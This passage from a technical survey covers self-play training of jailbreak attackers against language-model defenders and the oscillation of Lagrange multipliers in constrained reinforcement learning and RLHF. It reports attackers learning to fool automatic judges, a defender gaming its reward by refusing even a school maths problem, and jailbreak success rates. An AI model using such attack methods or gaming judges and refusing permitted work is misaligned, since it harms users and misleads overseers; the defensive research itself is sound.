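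Wallace and colleagues also tried the two extremes of timescale separation. In the first, they froze the attacker. Defenders trained this way improved more slowly and ended up less robust than those facing a learning attacker, even when the frozen attacker could query the defender. In the second, only the attacker learned, and it became good mainly at beating the defender it trained against. It did worse against others and was more likely to repeat one kind of attack. The paper gives no figures for the second comparison.

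*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents Self-RedTeam, a method that trains one network as both attacker and defender. The network rewrites requests to get past the defender, then answers them as the defender. When only the attacker learned, 86% of its attacks used a single tactic. When both roles learned, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks.

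When only the defender learned, it became nearly perfect against the fixed training attacks but generalised less well than in self-play, where the attacker also learned. Disguised harmful requests from the WildJailbreak test set succeeded against a 14-billion-parameter model 74% of the time before training, 51% after defender-only training and 27% after self-play. Self-play also used about 50% more training samples, which may explain part of the gap.

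### How long should each side's turn be?

Two other studies alternate between training an attacker and training a separate defender. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trains both with GRPO and gives the attacker a head start. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces EvoSafety, whose defender is a small model that writes a warning or instruction to place before each incoming prompt. The model it protects stays frozen.

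| Study | Learners | Schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | One network in both roles | Both roles in every update |
| Wallace and colleagues, controlled runs | Attacker and defender | Both in every iteration |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Attacker and defender | 10 updates each, in turn |
| Zhang and colleagues | Attacker and small defender | 100 to 250 updates each, in turn |

Longer turns bring each side closer to its best response, but also give it more time to specialise against one frozen opponent. Lengthening both sides' turns by the same factor doesn't change the timescale ratio. In EvoSafety, the attacker makes 600 updates and the defender makes 700, but the attacker's learning rate is three times the defender's, so the nominal ratio is about 2.6.

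Bullwinkel and colleagues tested both the turn length and the head start, with three seeds each and 300 training steps. These are the attack success rates against the resulting defenders, with standard deviations across seeds. Lower rates are better. DAN is a collection of jailbreak prompts written by people.

| Training | WildJailbreak | DAN | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns of 10 updates, with head start | 21.8 ± 5.4% | 22.9 ± 5.8% | 4.9 ± 1.2% |
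| Turns of 1 update, with head start | 22.9 ± 6.6% | 28.2 ± 5.9% | 6.0 ± 1.8% |
| Turns of 10 updates, no head start | 32.1 ± 16.9% | 29.4 ± 6.0% | 7.1 ± 1.5% |

The effect of turn length is no larger than the variation between seeds. The attacker's head start probably matters more, though its effect is also uncertain with so few runs. Without it, the defender soon dominates, because repelling weak attacks is easier than discovering good ones. The defender's reward then hardly varies between answers, so it has little to learn from. Warm-up therefore does more here than remove a temporary error.

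A more capable attacker helped too. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter attacker with a 14-billion-parameter one lowered the defender's failure rate on WildJailbreak from 31.7% to 21.2%. But the defender became more cautious, answering 88.8% of harmless requests that looked suspicious, down from 95.6%.

Comparisons between the methods provide little evidence about schedules, because the methods also differ in their rewards, algorithms and attackers. On the same 7-billion-parameter defender, Bullwinkel and colleagues list a WildJailbreak failure rate of 41.1% for Self-RedTeam and 8.5% for AdvGame, a method based on preference optimisation. AdvGame's defender also refused more harmless requests on another test. The average success rate of several attack methods was 11.6% against EvoSafety, compared with 19.9% against the best earlier defence. These figures are not comparable with the others because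 EvoSafety was tested on prompts that had already beaten the undefended models.

These experiments support letting both sides learn and starting with a competent attacker. None of them varied the ratio of learning speeds between the two extremes, so they don't show how many attacker updates each defender update needs.

### When the attacker beats the judge

An attacker is also a policy, and its reward model is the judge that decides whether its attack succeeded, so over-optimisation can occur here too. Zhang and colleagues saw this when they rewarded their attacker only for responses that an automatic judge labelled unsafe. The reward kept rising, but the attacker's prompts gradually had less to do with the requests they were meant to disguise, and one contained only formatting rules. The judge still gave high scores, although the responses no longer did what the original request asked.

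Their remedy gives the attacker no reward unless its prompt stays similar in meaning to the original request. Checking this before querying the protected model saves computation. But the check is a learned proxy, so an attacker may eventually find prompts that pass it but mean something else.

The defender can exploit its reward too. Zhang and colleagues found that a defender trained only on harmful requests learned to call for a refusal every time, and made a model reject a school mathematics problem that the model could otherwise solve. Mixing in harmless questions and rewarding correct answers to them fixed this. Liu and colleagues also train on harmless requests for this reason, as do Bullwinkel and colleagues.

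Such errors limit what an equilibrium can guarantee. Liu and colleagues prove that at a Nash equilibrium of their game, the judge scores the defender's answer to every prompt as safe, but they do not prove that training reaches an equilibrium. Their experiments give stronger evidence that the defender did not merely exploit the judge. They trained a model with one judge and evaluated it with another from a different family, and the results were better on 8 of 11 measures than with the original judge. The model also did better on attacks scored by entirely separate judges. But an attacker that plans over several turns of conversation still succeeded against the trained 7-billion-parameter model 80% of the time, down from 88%.

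### Progress or cycling?

Two learners with opposed objectives can cycle through the same strategies without improving, and the success rate during training can't rule this out. Suppose there are three kinds of attack, A, B and C, and each succeeds 10% of the time against a defender that has learned to resist it and 90% of the time otherwise. The attacker uses A, then B, then C, and the defender learns to resist each in turn. Whether the defender remembers or forgets the earlier kinds, the success rate during training starts at 90% for each new kind and falls to 10%.

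A developer can tell them apart by saving checkpoints of both sides during training and playing every attacker against every defender. The resulting success rates are below, with the forgetful defender's first.

| | Defender after A | Defender after B | Defender after C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker using A | 10% / 10% | 90% / 10% | 90% / 10% |
| Attacker using B | 90% / 90% | 10% / 10% | 90% / 10% |
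| Attacker using C | 90% / 90% | 90% / 90% | 10% / 10% |

Both have the same diagonal, where each attacker meets the defender of its own time, and the same entries below it, where newer attackers meet older defenders. They differ above the diagonal, where older attackers meet newer defenders. If old attacks work again there, the defender has forgotten, and the attacker can win by returning to A.

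The columns test the attacker in the same way. If it is accumulating skill, its later checkpoints should do at least as well as earlier ones against each defender. The first column would show a drop if the attacker went back to A.

Wallace and colleagues ran this test in one of their controlled experiments. Later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every defender checkpoint, so the attacker was accumulating skill instead of moving from one narrow strategy to the next. The main evidence that the defender wasn't forgetting is that its held-out test results rose almost steadily, though an average over many tests could hide the return of a particular weakness.

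Zhang and colleagues used a version that takes less compute, testing each round's attacker and defender against fixed opponents. Both improved from round to round. This corresponds to a single row or column of the table, so it can miss a weakness that only another opponent would reveal.

The full test needs n² pairings for n checkpoints of each side. Ten checkpoints per side make 100 pairings, and with 200 attempts in each, the standard error of a success rate is at most about 3.5 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a large increase in success rate when a weakness returns, but not a small one.

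Even a perfect table covers only the strategies that arose during the run. In catastrophic overfitting, every attacker is the same single-step procedure, so a table of these attackers would show steady progress while the model lost all its robustness. A developer therefore also needs stronger attackers from outside the loop, such as a new one trained against the frozen final defender until it stops improving.

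### Many opponents and stored attacks

In preliminary runs with a single defender, Wallace and colleagues' attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. This is a sensible way to maximise reward, since an attack that works once will usually work again. Bullwinkel and colleagues saw the same narrowing even though their defender kept learning. They tried two methods that keep the attacker's wording varied, but neither restored a variety of strategies. They suspect this lack of variety is why their defender stayed relatively weak against the DAN prompts.

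A population of defenders changes the attacker's incentive by rewarding it for identifying which defender it faces. Suppose the example above has three defenders that each resist a different kind of attack. An attacker that always uses A succeeds 63% of the time on average, while one that first identifies the defender can succeed 90% of the time. Wallace and colleagues trained an attacker against nine frozen defenders, then replayed the attacks it found for each one against the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, so the attacker had learned to look for weaknesses specific to each defender.

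Stored attacks keep exposing the defender to old threats, and so serve the same purpose for it as a population does for the attacker. Ma and colleagues used a pool of earlier comparisons in this way for their discriminator. If half of each batch is old, however, the defender sees only half as many new attacks per update and adapts to them more slowly.

EvoSafety stores past attacks outside the network. Before responding to a prompt, its defender looks up the two successful attacks most similar to it. Without this lookup, the success rate of attacks from methods used in training rose from 13.3% to 20.6% on a 4-billion-parameter model and from 3.8% to 9.9% on a 70-billion-parameter one.

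Adding new attacks to the store also improves the defence without retraining. Against an attack method that EvoSafety had not seen, this cut the attack success rate from 14.8% to 4.3% on the smallest model, but only from 21.7% to 19.9% on the largest. An update to the store takes effect immediately, so it reduces lag in a way that changing the learning rate cannot. But the defender still has to recognise that a new prompt resembles a stored attack.

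### The production run

For the main GPT-Red run, Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5 and trained the attacker against a range of defenders, including past models up to GPT-5.5. The tasks were far more varied than in the controlled experiments and included web browsing, email and coding. The run used about as much computation as the reinforcement-learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues then included attacks generated by GPT-Red in the training of GPT-5.6. Weaker versions of the attacker had contributed to each production model since GPT-5.2, so attacker and defender also improve in a slow outer loop, from one model generation to the next.

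In a simulated red-teaming exercise, GPT-Red's success rate fell with each model generation and was below 4% against GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a human-written set, after a correction for one grading error. On the hardest held-out attacks and tasks, its robustness rose during training to between about 50% and 89%. Successive models differ in many ways, so these results don't isolate GPT-Red's contribution.

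The 4% figure may also make GPT-5.6 look more robust than it is. GPT-Red could query GPT-5.6 during the exercise, but it had been trained against earlier models. Its success rate may therefore have fallen partly because its training had not caught up with the new model. Training GPT-Red further against a frozen GPT-5.6 would show how much of the fall this explains.

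## Why do Lagrange multipliers oscillate, and should they be slow or fast?

A Lagrange multiplier is a much simpler opponent than a trained attacker. It is a single number, λ, that sets the penalty per unit of the unwanted quantity C in the objective J − λ(C − d). λ rises while C is above its limit d and falls while C is below it. If the limit makes a difference, the best policy at the right λ just meets it.

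The multiplier is a running total of past violations, so it overshoots. Suppose C has been above its limit for a while and has just returned to it. The multiplier has been rising the whole time, so it is now too high, and the policy keeps pushing C down. The multiplier then falls, but by the time C climbs back to the limit, the multiplier is too low, and C goes over again. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) shows this oscillation throughout the training of a simulated four-legged robot, with C and the multiplier a quarter of a cycle apart.

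### A weight on a spring

Let one number θ stand for the policy. Its reward is −aθ²/2, which is highest at θ = 0, and its violation C − d is cθ + b. The curvature a measures how sharply the reward falls as the policy moves away from its favourite point, and the sensitivity c measures how much the violation changes per unit of θ. With time measured on the policy's clock, the pair follows

dθ/dt = −aθ − cλ, dλ/dt = r(cθ + b),

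where r is the multiplier-to-policy ratio, the multiplier's step size divided by the policy's. The pair comes to rest at θ = −b/c and λ = ab/c². Let x be the distance of θ from its resting point. Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second gives

d²x/dt² + a · dx/dt + rc² · x = 0.

This is the equation of a weight on a spring, with friction a and stiffness rc². Stooke and colleagues credit Platt and Barr with the general form, from 1988. What matters is the damping ratio,

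ζ = (a/2c)/√r.

The pair oscillates if ζ is less than 1 and otherwise returns to rest without oscillating. A faster multiplier makes the spring stiffer without adding friction.

In the table, a, b and c are all 1, so the final multiplier is also 1. Each run starts with θ and λ at zero. The last column adds up the violation over time until the policy first meets the limit.

| r | Eigenvalues | Damping ratio ζ | Highest multiplier | Total violation |
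|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.010 and −0.990 | 5 | 1 | 100 |
| 0.25 | −0.5, twice | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | −0.5 ± 0.87i | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 117 | −0.5 ± 10.8i | 0.05 | 11 | 0.09 |

At r = 0.01 the policy is a hundred times faster than the multiplier and nothing oscillates. But the total violation is 100, because the multiplier rises only by adding up violations, and at this speed it takes 100 units of violation to raise it to 1. At r = 117 the policy meets the limit almost at once, but the multiplier rises to eleven times its final value and the policy backs off nearly twice as far as necessary, which lowers the reward.

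Above r = 0.25, a faster multiplier doesn't make the pair settle sooner, because the real part of the eigenvalues stays at −0.5. The best ratio for a plain multiplier is therefore around a²/(4c²), or somewhat higher if violations matter more than lost reward.

In practice nobody knows a and c, but a training curve gives a rough idea of the damping. If each peak in the cost is half as high above the limit as the one before, ζ is about 0.11. Since ζ is proportional to 1/√r, removing the oscillation completely would take a multiplier learning rate about 80 times lower. A rate about 20 times lower would give ζ = 0.5, where each swing is only 16% as large as the previous one. (Noise can keep an oscillation going that would otherwise die out, and the damping then looks weaker than it is.)

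### Slow in theory, fast in the code

All the damping in this system comes from the policy, because J − λ(C − d) is linear in λ and the multiplier therefore has no curvature of its own. If the policy is held fixed, λ rises forever when C is just above d and falls to zero when C is just below it. If the policy's curvature a were also zero, the pair would reduce to the game wu, which circles and doesn't converge at any ratio of learning rates.

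An uncapped multiplier can't be the fast variable in the two-timescale theorem, because it has no equilibrium to settle at when the policy is held fixed. The policy can be the fast variable, because it settles at θ = −cλ/a for a fixed multiplier λ, and the reduced dynamics of the multiplier are then stable. Borkar (2005), in *An actor-critic algorithm for constrained markov decision processes*, analysed a scheme of this kind using the envelope theorem (a relative of Danskin's theorem), which allows the multiplier's update to be computed as if the policy were fixed.

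In Borkar's scheme, the critic updates fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest. Panda and Bhatnagar (2023), in *Finite Time Analysis of Constrained Actor Critic and Constrained Natural Actor Critic*, kept this order and worked out how many samples it needs. Reducing the squared gradient of the Lagrangian to ε takes on the order of ε^(−2.5) samples, up to logarithms, or about 100,000 for ε = 0.01 if constants are ignored. An earlier bound for unconstrained actor-critic learning has the same rate, so the third timescale doesn't worsen the exponent. In their tests on three simulated robot tasks, every algorithm met its average cost limit.

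Software libraries do the opposite and set a higher learning rate for the multiplier than for the policy. Baelde compared the default rates, as of August 2026, in three widely used codebases for constrained reinforcement learning. OpenAI's safety-starter-agents uses 3 × 10⁻⁴ for the policy and 5 × 10⁻² for the multiplier, a ratio of 167. OmniSafe and Safe-Policy-Optimization both use 3.5 × 10⁻² for the multiplier, which is 117 times the policy rate.

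These ratios are upper bounds because all three codebases update the multiplier once per batch of experience, while the policy takes many gradient steps on the same batch. With 40 policy steps per batch, a nominal ratio of 117 would be an effective ratio of about 3, and with a = c = 1 the damping ratio would be 0.29 instead of 0.05. Baelde argues that the multiplier is still faster than the policy. That seems likely, but the comparison assumes that a/c is about 1, and a/c depends on the units of reward and cost. Multiplying all rewards by ten raises a tenfold, so the same learning rates give ten times the damping ratio.

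There is still a good reason to want a fast multiplier. Stooke and colleagues point out that a slow one can let the policy break its limit for many updates before the penalty takes full effect. Such violations are hard to accept on a real robot. They may do no harm in a simulator, or when training a language model on stored prompts, so a slow multiplier is easier to defend in those settings.

### A limit that moves

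Baelde's application is budget pacing, in which an agent bids for advertising space and has to spend a set budget over the day. Traffic and competition change between night and evening, so the right price changes too. If the constraint level oscillates slowly with amplitude A, the correct multiplier oscillates with amplitude aA/c², whatever the learning rates. An oscillating multiplier may therefore be tracking its correct value.

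A slow multiplier follows only changes in the limit that are slower than about rc²/a, while a fast one follows quicker changes but also resonates. If the limit moves at the pair's natural frequency, c√r, the multiplier swings up to rc²/a² times as far as it should, which is a factor of ten when a = c = 1 and r = 10. Baelde's simulations agreed with this formula to within a factor of 1.5. The formula stops applying once the swings are large enough to bring the multiplier to zero.

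### Two estimates of the same cost

So far the policy and the multiplier have shared one sensitivity c. In all three codebases, though, they use different cost estimates. The policy learns from a trained cost critic because it needs a gradient. Updating the multiplier requires only the size of the violation, so it uses the raw average cost of the latest batch. When the environment changes, the raw average changes with it, while the critic lags behind.

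Let c₁ be the sensitivity in the policy's update and c₂ the one in the multiplier's, and let x and y be the distances of θ and λ from rest. A measure of the total displacement is rx² + y², and it changes at the rate

−2ar·x² + 2r(c₂ − c₁)·xy.

If c₁ and c₂ are equal, the second term vanishes and the displacement can never grow, however wildly the shared sensitivity varies. If they differ, the second term can add displacement, much as a child gets a swing going by moving at the right moments. This works best when the difference varies at twice the natural frequency. Suppose c₁ varies by a fraction ε₁ around its average and c₂ by a fraction ε₂, in step with each other. Baelde shows that the pair becomes unstable when

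|ε₂ − ε₁| > 4ζ,

to a first approximation. With a = c = 1, a difference of 0.2 is enough at r = 100. At r = 1 the threshold is 2, which is as large as the difference can get, and below r = 0.25 there is no oscillation to amplify. If the variation is spread over many frequencies instead of one, the threshold is higher.

At OmniSafe's default rates, the dangerous frequency corresponds to a period of about 970 updates. If each update takes one to ten minutes, that period lasts between 16 hours and a week, so a daily cycle could match it.

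Baelde tested the theory on soft actor-critic, a standard deep reinforcement-learning algorithm. In the tiny task, the agent picks one number between 0 and 1, whose cost rises and falls in a cycle. The cost critic learned from a buffer covering many cycles, so it averaged out the variation, while the multiplier used the last ten steps. Baelde made the predictions before the runs, and revised the ones for the larger variation before looking at the data.

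When the sensitivity varied by 40%, the multiplier locked into a large oscillation at half the driving frequency in all 10 runs at r = 100 and in none of the 10 at r = 10. When the sensitivity varied by 80%, the multiplier locked in 9 of 10 runs at r = 10, at the frequency the theory gave, and in none of the 50 at r = 1. Giving the critic the phase of the cycle, so that both updates used the same sensitivity, prevented locking in all 75 runs.

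The damage was moderate. In the 40% case at r = 100, the return fell from 0.248 without variation to 0.227 with locking and 0.238 with the better-informed critic. The agent still met its limit on average.

This is good evidence for the mechanism, but the theory reduces a policy to one parameter near one solution. A large network has a different curvature in every direction, and the experiment used plain gradient steps, not Adam. Using the critic for both updates also turns any constant bias in the critic into a constant error in the limit the policy meets, though a developer can measure that error against the raw cost and shift the target to compensate.

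### Adding friction

If the problem is a stiff spring with too little friction, one can add friction. Control engineers have long done this with PID controllers, named after their proportional, integral and derivative terms. The ordinary multiplier is purely integral, a sum of past violations. Stooke and colleagues set

λ = K_P · (current violation) + K_I · (sum of past violations) + K_D · (latest rise in cost),

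with λ and the running sum kept at zero or above. In the spring equation, the proportional term raises the friction from a to a + K_P·c². With a = c = 1 and r = 117, a K_P of about 20.6 brings the damping ratio up to 1, and the pair then settles at a rate of 10.8 instead of 0.5. With enough friction, a fast multiplier really does settle faster.

Their experiments used Safety Gym, where simulated robots must reach goals while avoiding hazards. The ordinary multiplier oscillated or overshot in most environments. Raising K_I made the cost oscillations smaller and quicker until they disappeared, but at high K_I the multiplier swung between extremes and the robots earned less reward. The proportional term removed most of the oscillation over a wide range of K_I and kept rewards high. The derivative term could also prevent the initial overshoot. They also rescaled the cost gradient to the same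 length as the reward gradient. One group of settings then worked almost identically when they changed the reward scale by a factor of 100.

*Saute RL* (2022), however, found no significant difference between PID control and an ordinary multiplier, even after a lot of tuning. On a task with a simulated car, the average safety cost was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without, at the same reward, but the worst 1% of episodes had safety costs of at least 83 with PID and 64 without. The benefit of PID control probably depends on whether the ordinary multiplier was oscillating.

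In Baelde's small agent, PID control worked better than the linear theory predicted. According to the theory, a proportional gain of 1 would only double the threshold, leaving the agent unstable at r = 100. But only 2 of 50 runs locked, compared with 29 of 50 with the plain multiplier, because the multiplier repeatedly hit zero, which interrupted the oscillation. At the centre of the unstable range, PID control recovered less of the lost reward than the better-informed critic did.

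In Baelde's theory, a faster multiplier amplifies the worst oscillation, whereas Stooke and colleagues saw cost oscillations shrink as K_I grew. Baelde suggests that the disturbances in Stooke's runs stayed at the same frequencies while the natural frequency rose above them. This is consistent with the spring model, in which a disturbance at a fixed frequency well below c√r causes a swing in cost proportional to 1/r. If Baelde's explanation is right, the oscillation should first grow and then shrink as K_I increases, but nobody has checked this yet.

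### The same friction from a penalty

The augmented Lagrangian method is an older remedy. It adds a penalty on the squared violation, so for a constraint g = 0 the policy minimises f + λg + (k/2)g², where f is its loss. The gradient of this is

∇f + (λ + k·g)∇g.

The policy therefore moves as if proportional-integral (PI) control set the multiplier to λ + k·g, where λ is a sum of past violations and k·g is proportional to the current one. *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise* (Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) proves that PI control and the augmented Lagrangian method produce exactly the same sequence of policies for equality constraints. For inequality constraints, it proves that both can converge to the same solutions.

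The equivalence gives PI control a new guarantee. An ordinary multiplier can fail to reach some valid solutions because the Lagrangian curves downward there. In the spring model, a is then negative, say −0.5, and the pair spirals outwards at every r. With c = 1, any K_P above 0.5 makes the friction positive. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien show that a large enough gain does this for every well-behaved local solution, although too large a gain makes the problem badly conditioned.

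The guarantee holds only if the policy takes one gradient step per multiplier update. With several steps, the penalty's contribution k·g is recalculated at each step, while the PI multiplier stays fixed. PPO, which most of these experiments use, takes many steps per batch. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien recommend using the penalty explicitly in such cases.

In *PPO-EAL*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) do this for robots, adding a squared penalty on violations to PPO's objective. They show that a finite penalty strength is enough for the solutions to match those of the original problem. They also add k·(new cost − old cost) to the multiplier at every update, which they call momentum. These differences sum to k times the total change in cost, so as long as the multiplier stays above zero, this is the proportional term again, and both it and the squared penalty damp the oscillations. They tested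 the method on tasks from balancing a pole to four-legged walking, and on a real robot assembling gears it succeeded more often and with lower peak contact force.

The convergence proof keeps the multiplier slow. It also assumes that the limiting dynamics have no cycles, so it isn't evidence that the method prevents cycles.

### Giving the multiplier an equilibrium

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, change the multiplier's objective so that the multiplier has a best value for each policy. They first observe that if λ is capped, the exact best response to a fixed policy is zero when the cost is under the limit and the maximum when it is over, which they call bang-bang switching.

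The simplest fix is to add a quadratic term λ²/(2β) to the objective minimised over the multiplier λ. The optimal multiplier is then β times the violation, or zero if there is no violation. But this is proportional control without the integral term, so the multiplier stays positive only if the violation persists. If the correct multiplier is 1 and β is 10, the constrained quantity settles 0.1 above its limit.

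Yu and colleagues therefore add a second cost estimate m, an average in which episodes with a high reward after penalties count for more. Away from its bounds, the multiplier satisfies

λ = β(C + m − d).

The penalty can now start before the average cost reaches the limit. With a limit of 25, an average cost of 15 and m = 12, the multiplier λ is already positive. A short numerical search finds λ for each batch, so there is no multiplier learning rate to choose.

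The difficulty is now choosing β. The policy settles exactly at the limit only if β equals the correct multiplier divided by m, and neither that multiplier nor m is known in advance. A larger β tightens the paper's bound on the violation but makes the multiplier more sensitive, and the convergence proof requires the combined sensitivity of policy and multiplier to be below one.

On HASARD, a benchmark in which agents act from camera images, the method earned more reward than the human baseline in 6 of 18 settings while staying within the cost budget. In 4 of those 6, it also had a lower cost than the humans. This shows that the method is practical, but a comparison with humans gives little evidence of how much the new multiplier rule contributed.

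### Multipliers for language models

*Safe RLHF* (2023) applied Lagrange multipliers to chatbot training. It trains a reward model on judgements of which answer is more helpful and a separate cost model on judgements of which is more harmful. It then trains the policy to maximise the reward while keeping the average cost below a limit. It divides the training loss by 1 + λ, where λ is the multiplier, so that a large multiplier doesn't cause huge policy steps. At λ = 9, the reward gets a tenth of the weight and the cost nine tenths.

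The multiplier in *Safe RLHF* uses a moving average of the cost model's scores. Averaging reduces noise, but it also adds a delay. Let the average follow the violation at speed ρ relative to the policy. The spring model, which was stable at every r, is then stable only if

a(a + ρ) > rc².

With a = c = 1, the ratio r has to be below 1 + ρ. If the multiplier is 100 times as fast as the policy, the average has to be about 99 times as fast as the policy, so it hardly smooths anything. The effect was milder in Baelde's agent, where averaging over just ten steps roughly halved the damping ratio, from 0.063 to 0.034.

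*Safe RLHF-V* (2025), a version for models that also take images, updates the logarithm of the multiplier,

ln λ ← ln λ + (step size) · λ · (average violation).

This keeps λ positive, but it also makes the speed of λ depend on its size. For small steps, λ changes by the step size times λ² times the violation, so it reacts a hundred times more slowly at λ = 0.1 than at λ = 1. A multiplier that has fallen close to zero while the constraint was satisfied will be slow to respond to a new violation, and one that has overshot will move very fast.

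The KL penalty helps damp the oscillation. The average reward is linear in the answer probabilities, so all of the policy's curvature with respect to those probabilities comes from the KL penalty. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) notes that the penalised problem has an exact solution when the multipliers are fixed. To counter oscillation, the paper uses the optimistic update, the look-ahead method that also makes the circling game converge.

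Other papers avoid a learned multiplier. *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) calls the joint training in *Safe RLHF* more complex and unstable than ordinary RLHF, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty instead.

Even a steady multiplier controls only the average cost. If 99% of answers have a cost of −1 and 1% have a cost of 50, the average is −0.49, which satisfies a limit of zero. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) lists methods that change this. HC-RLHF requires a high-confidence guarantee, and RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs.

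Limits on answer length are an easier case, because a program can count tokens exactly. *LACONIC* (2026) rewards a reasoning model for correct answers and holds its average answer length to a budget B by subtracting λ(L − B)/B from the reward for each answer of length L. *Leash* (2025) also limits the average length. *LACONIC* computes both the policy's penalty and the multiplier's update from the same token counts, so it doesn't need a learned cost model that could become outdated.

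If the multiplier λ overshoots, it can still reward the model for not answering. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, before the length term is added. A correct answer that uses the full length budget B has a total reward of 1, while an almost empty wrong answer has a total of about λ. If λ swings above 1 and nothing caps it, the almost empty answer earns more. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) instead minimises the length budget while holding accuracy above a threshold. The budget then becomes a third learner, with its own learning rate alongside those of the model and the multiplier.

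A multiplier can also stop a policy from over-optimising its reward model. In Moskovitz and colleagues' 2023 method, the developer first finds the proxy reward at which the gold reward peaks, then trains the policy to reach that level and stay there. A tanh function keeps the multipliers between −1 and 1. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reimplemented the method and found that tanh made the multipliers too slow, so they stayed high long after the policy had met its target. This happens because tanh is nearly flat near its limits. At an output of 0.99 its slope is about 0.02, so the multiplier moves 50 times more slowly than it does near zero. Clipping the multipliers at −1 and 1 instead avoided the problem. The method still needs gold scores to find the peak, and the peak may move if the reward model is retrained.

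The strength κ of the KL penalty can also be a Lagrange multiplier. The developer picks a target for the KL divergence between the policy and its starting model, and a controller raises κ while the KL is above the target and lowers κ while it is below. This is useful when the reward model keeps changing. If the rewards of the starting model's answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best policy has a KL of σ²/(2κ²), which is 8 when σ = 1 and κ = 0.25. If a retrained reward model doubles the spread of its scores, the KL grows to 32 under a fixed κ, while a controller doubles κ and returns the KL to 8.

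This multiplier also has an advantage over one that penalizes harm or length. In the general form of the spring equation, the friction is the curvature of the policy's loss plus λ times the curvature of the constraint. The KL divergence is strongly curved, so raising κ adds friction as well as strengthening the penalty. The controller still has to be fast enough to keep up with the reward model, and the reward model's scores have to be reliable at the target KL.
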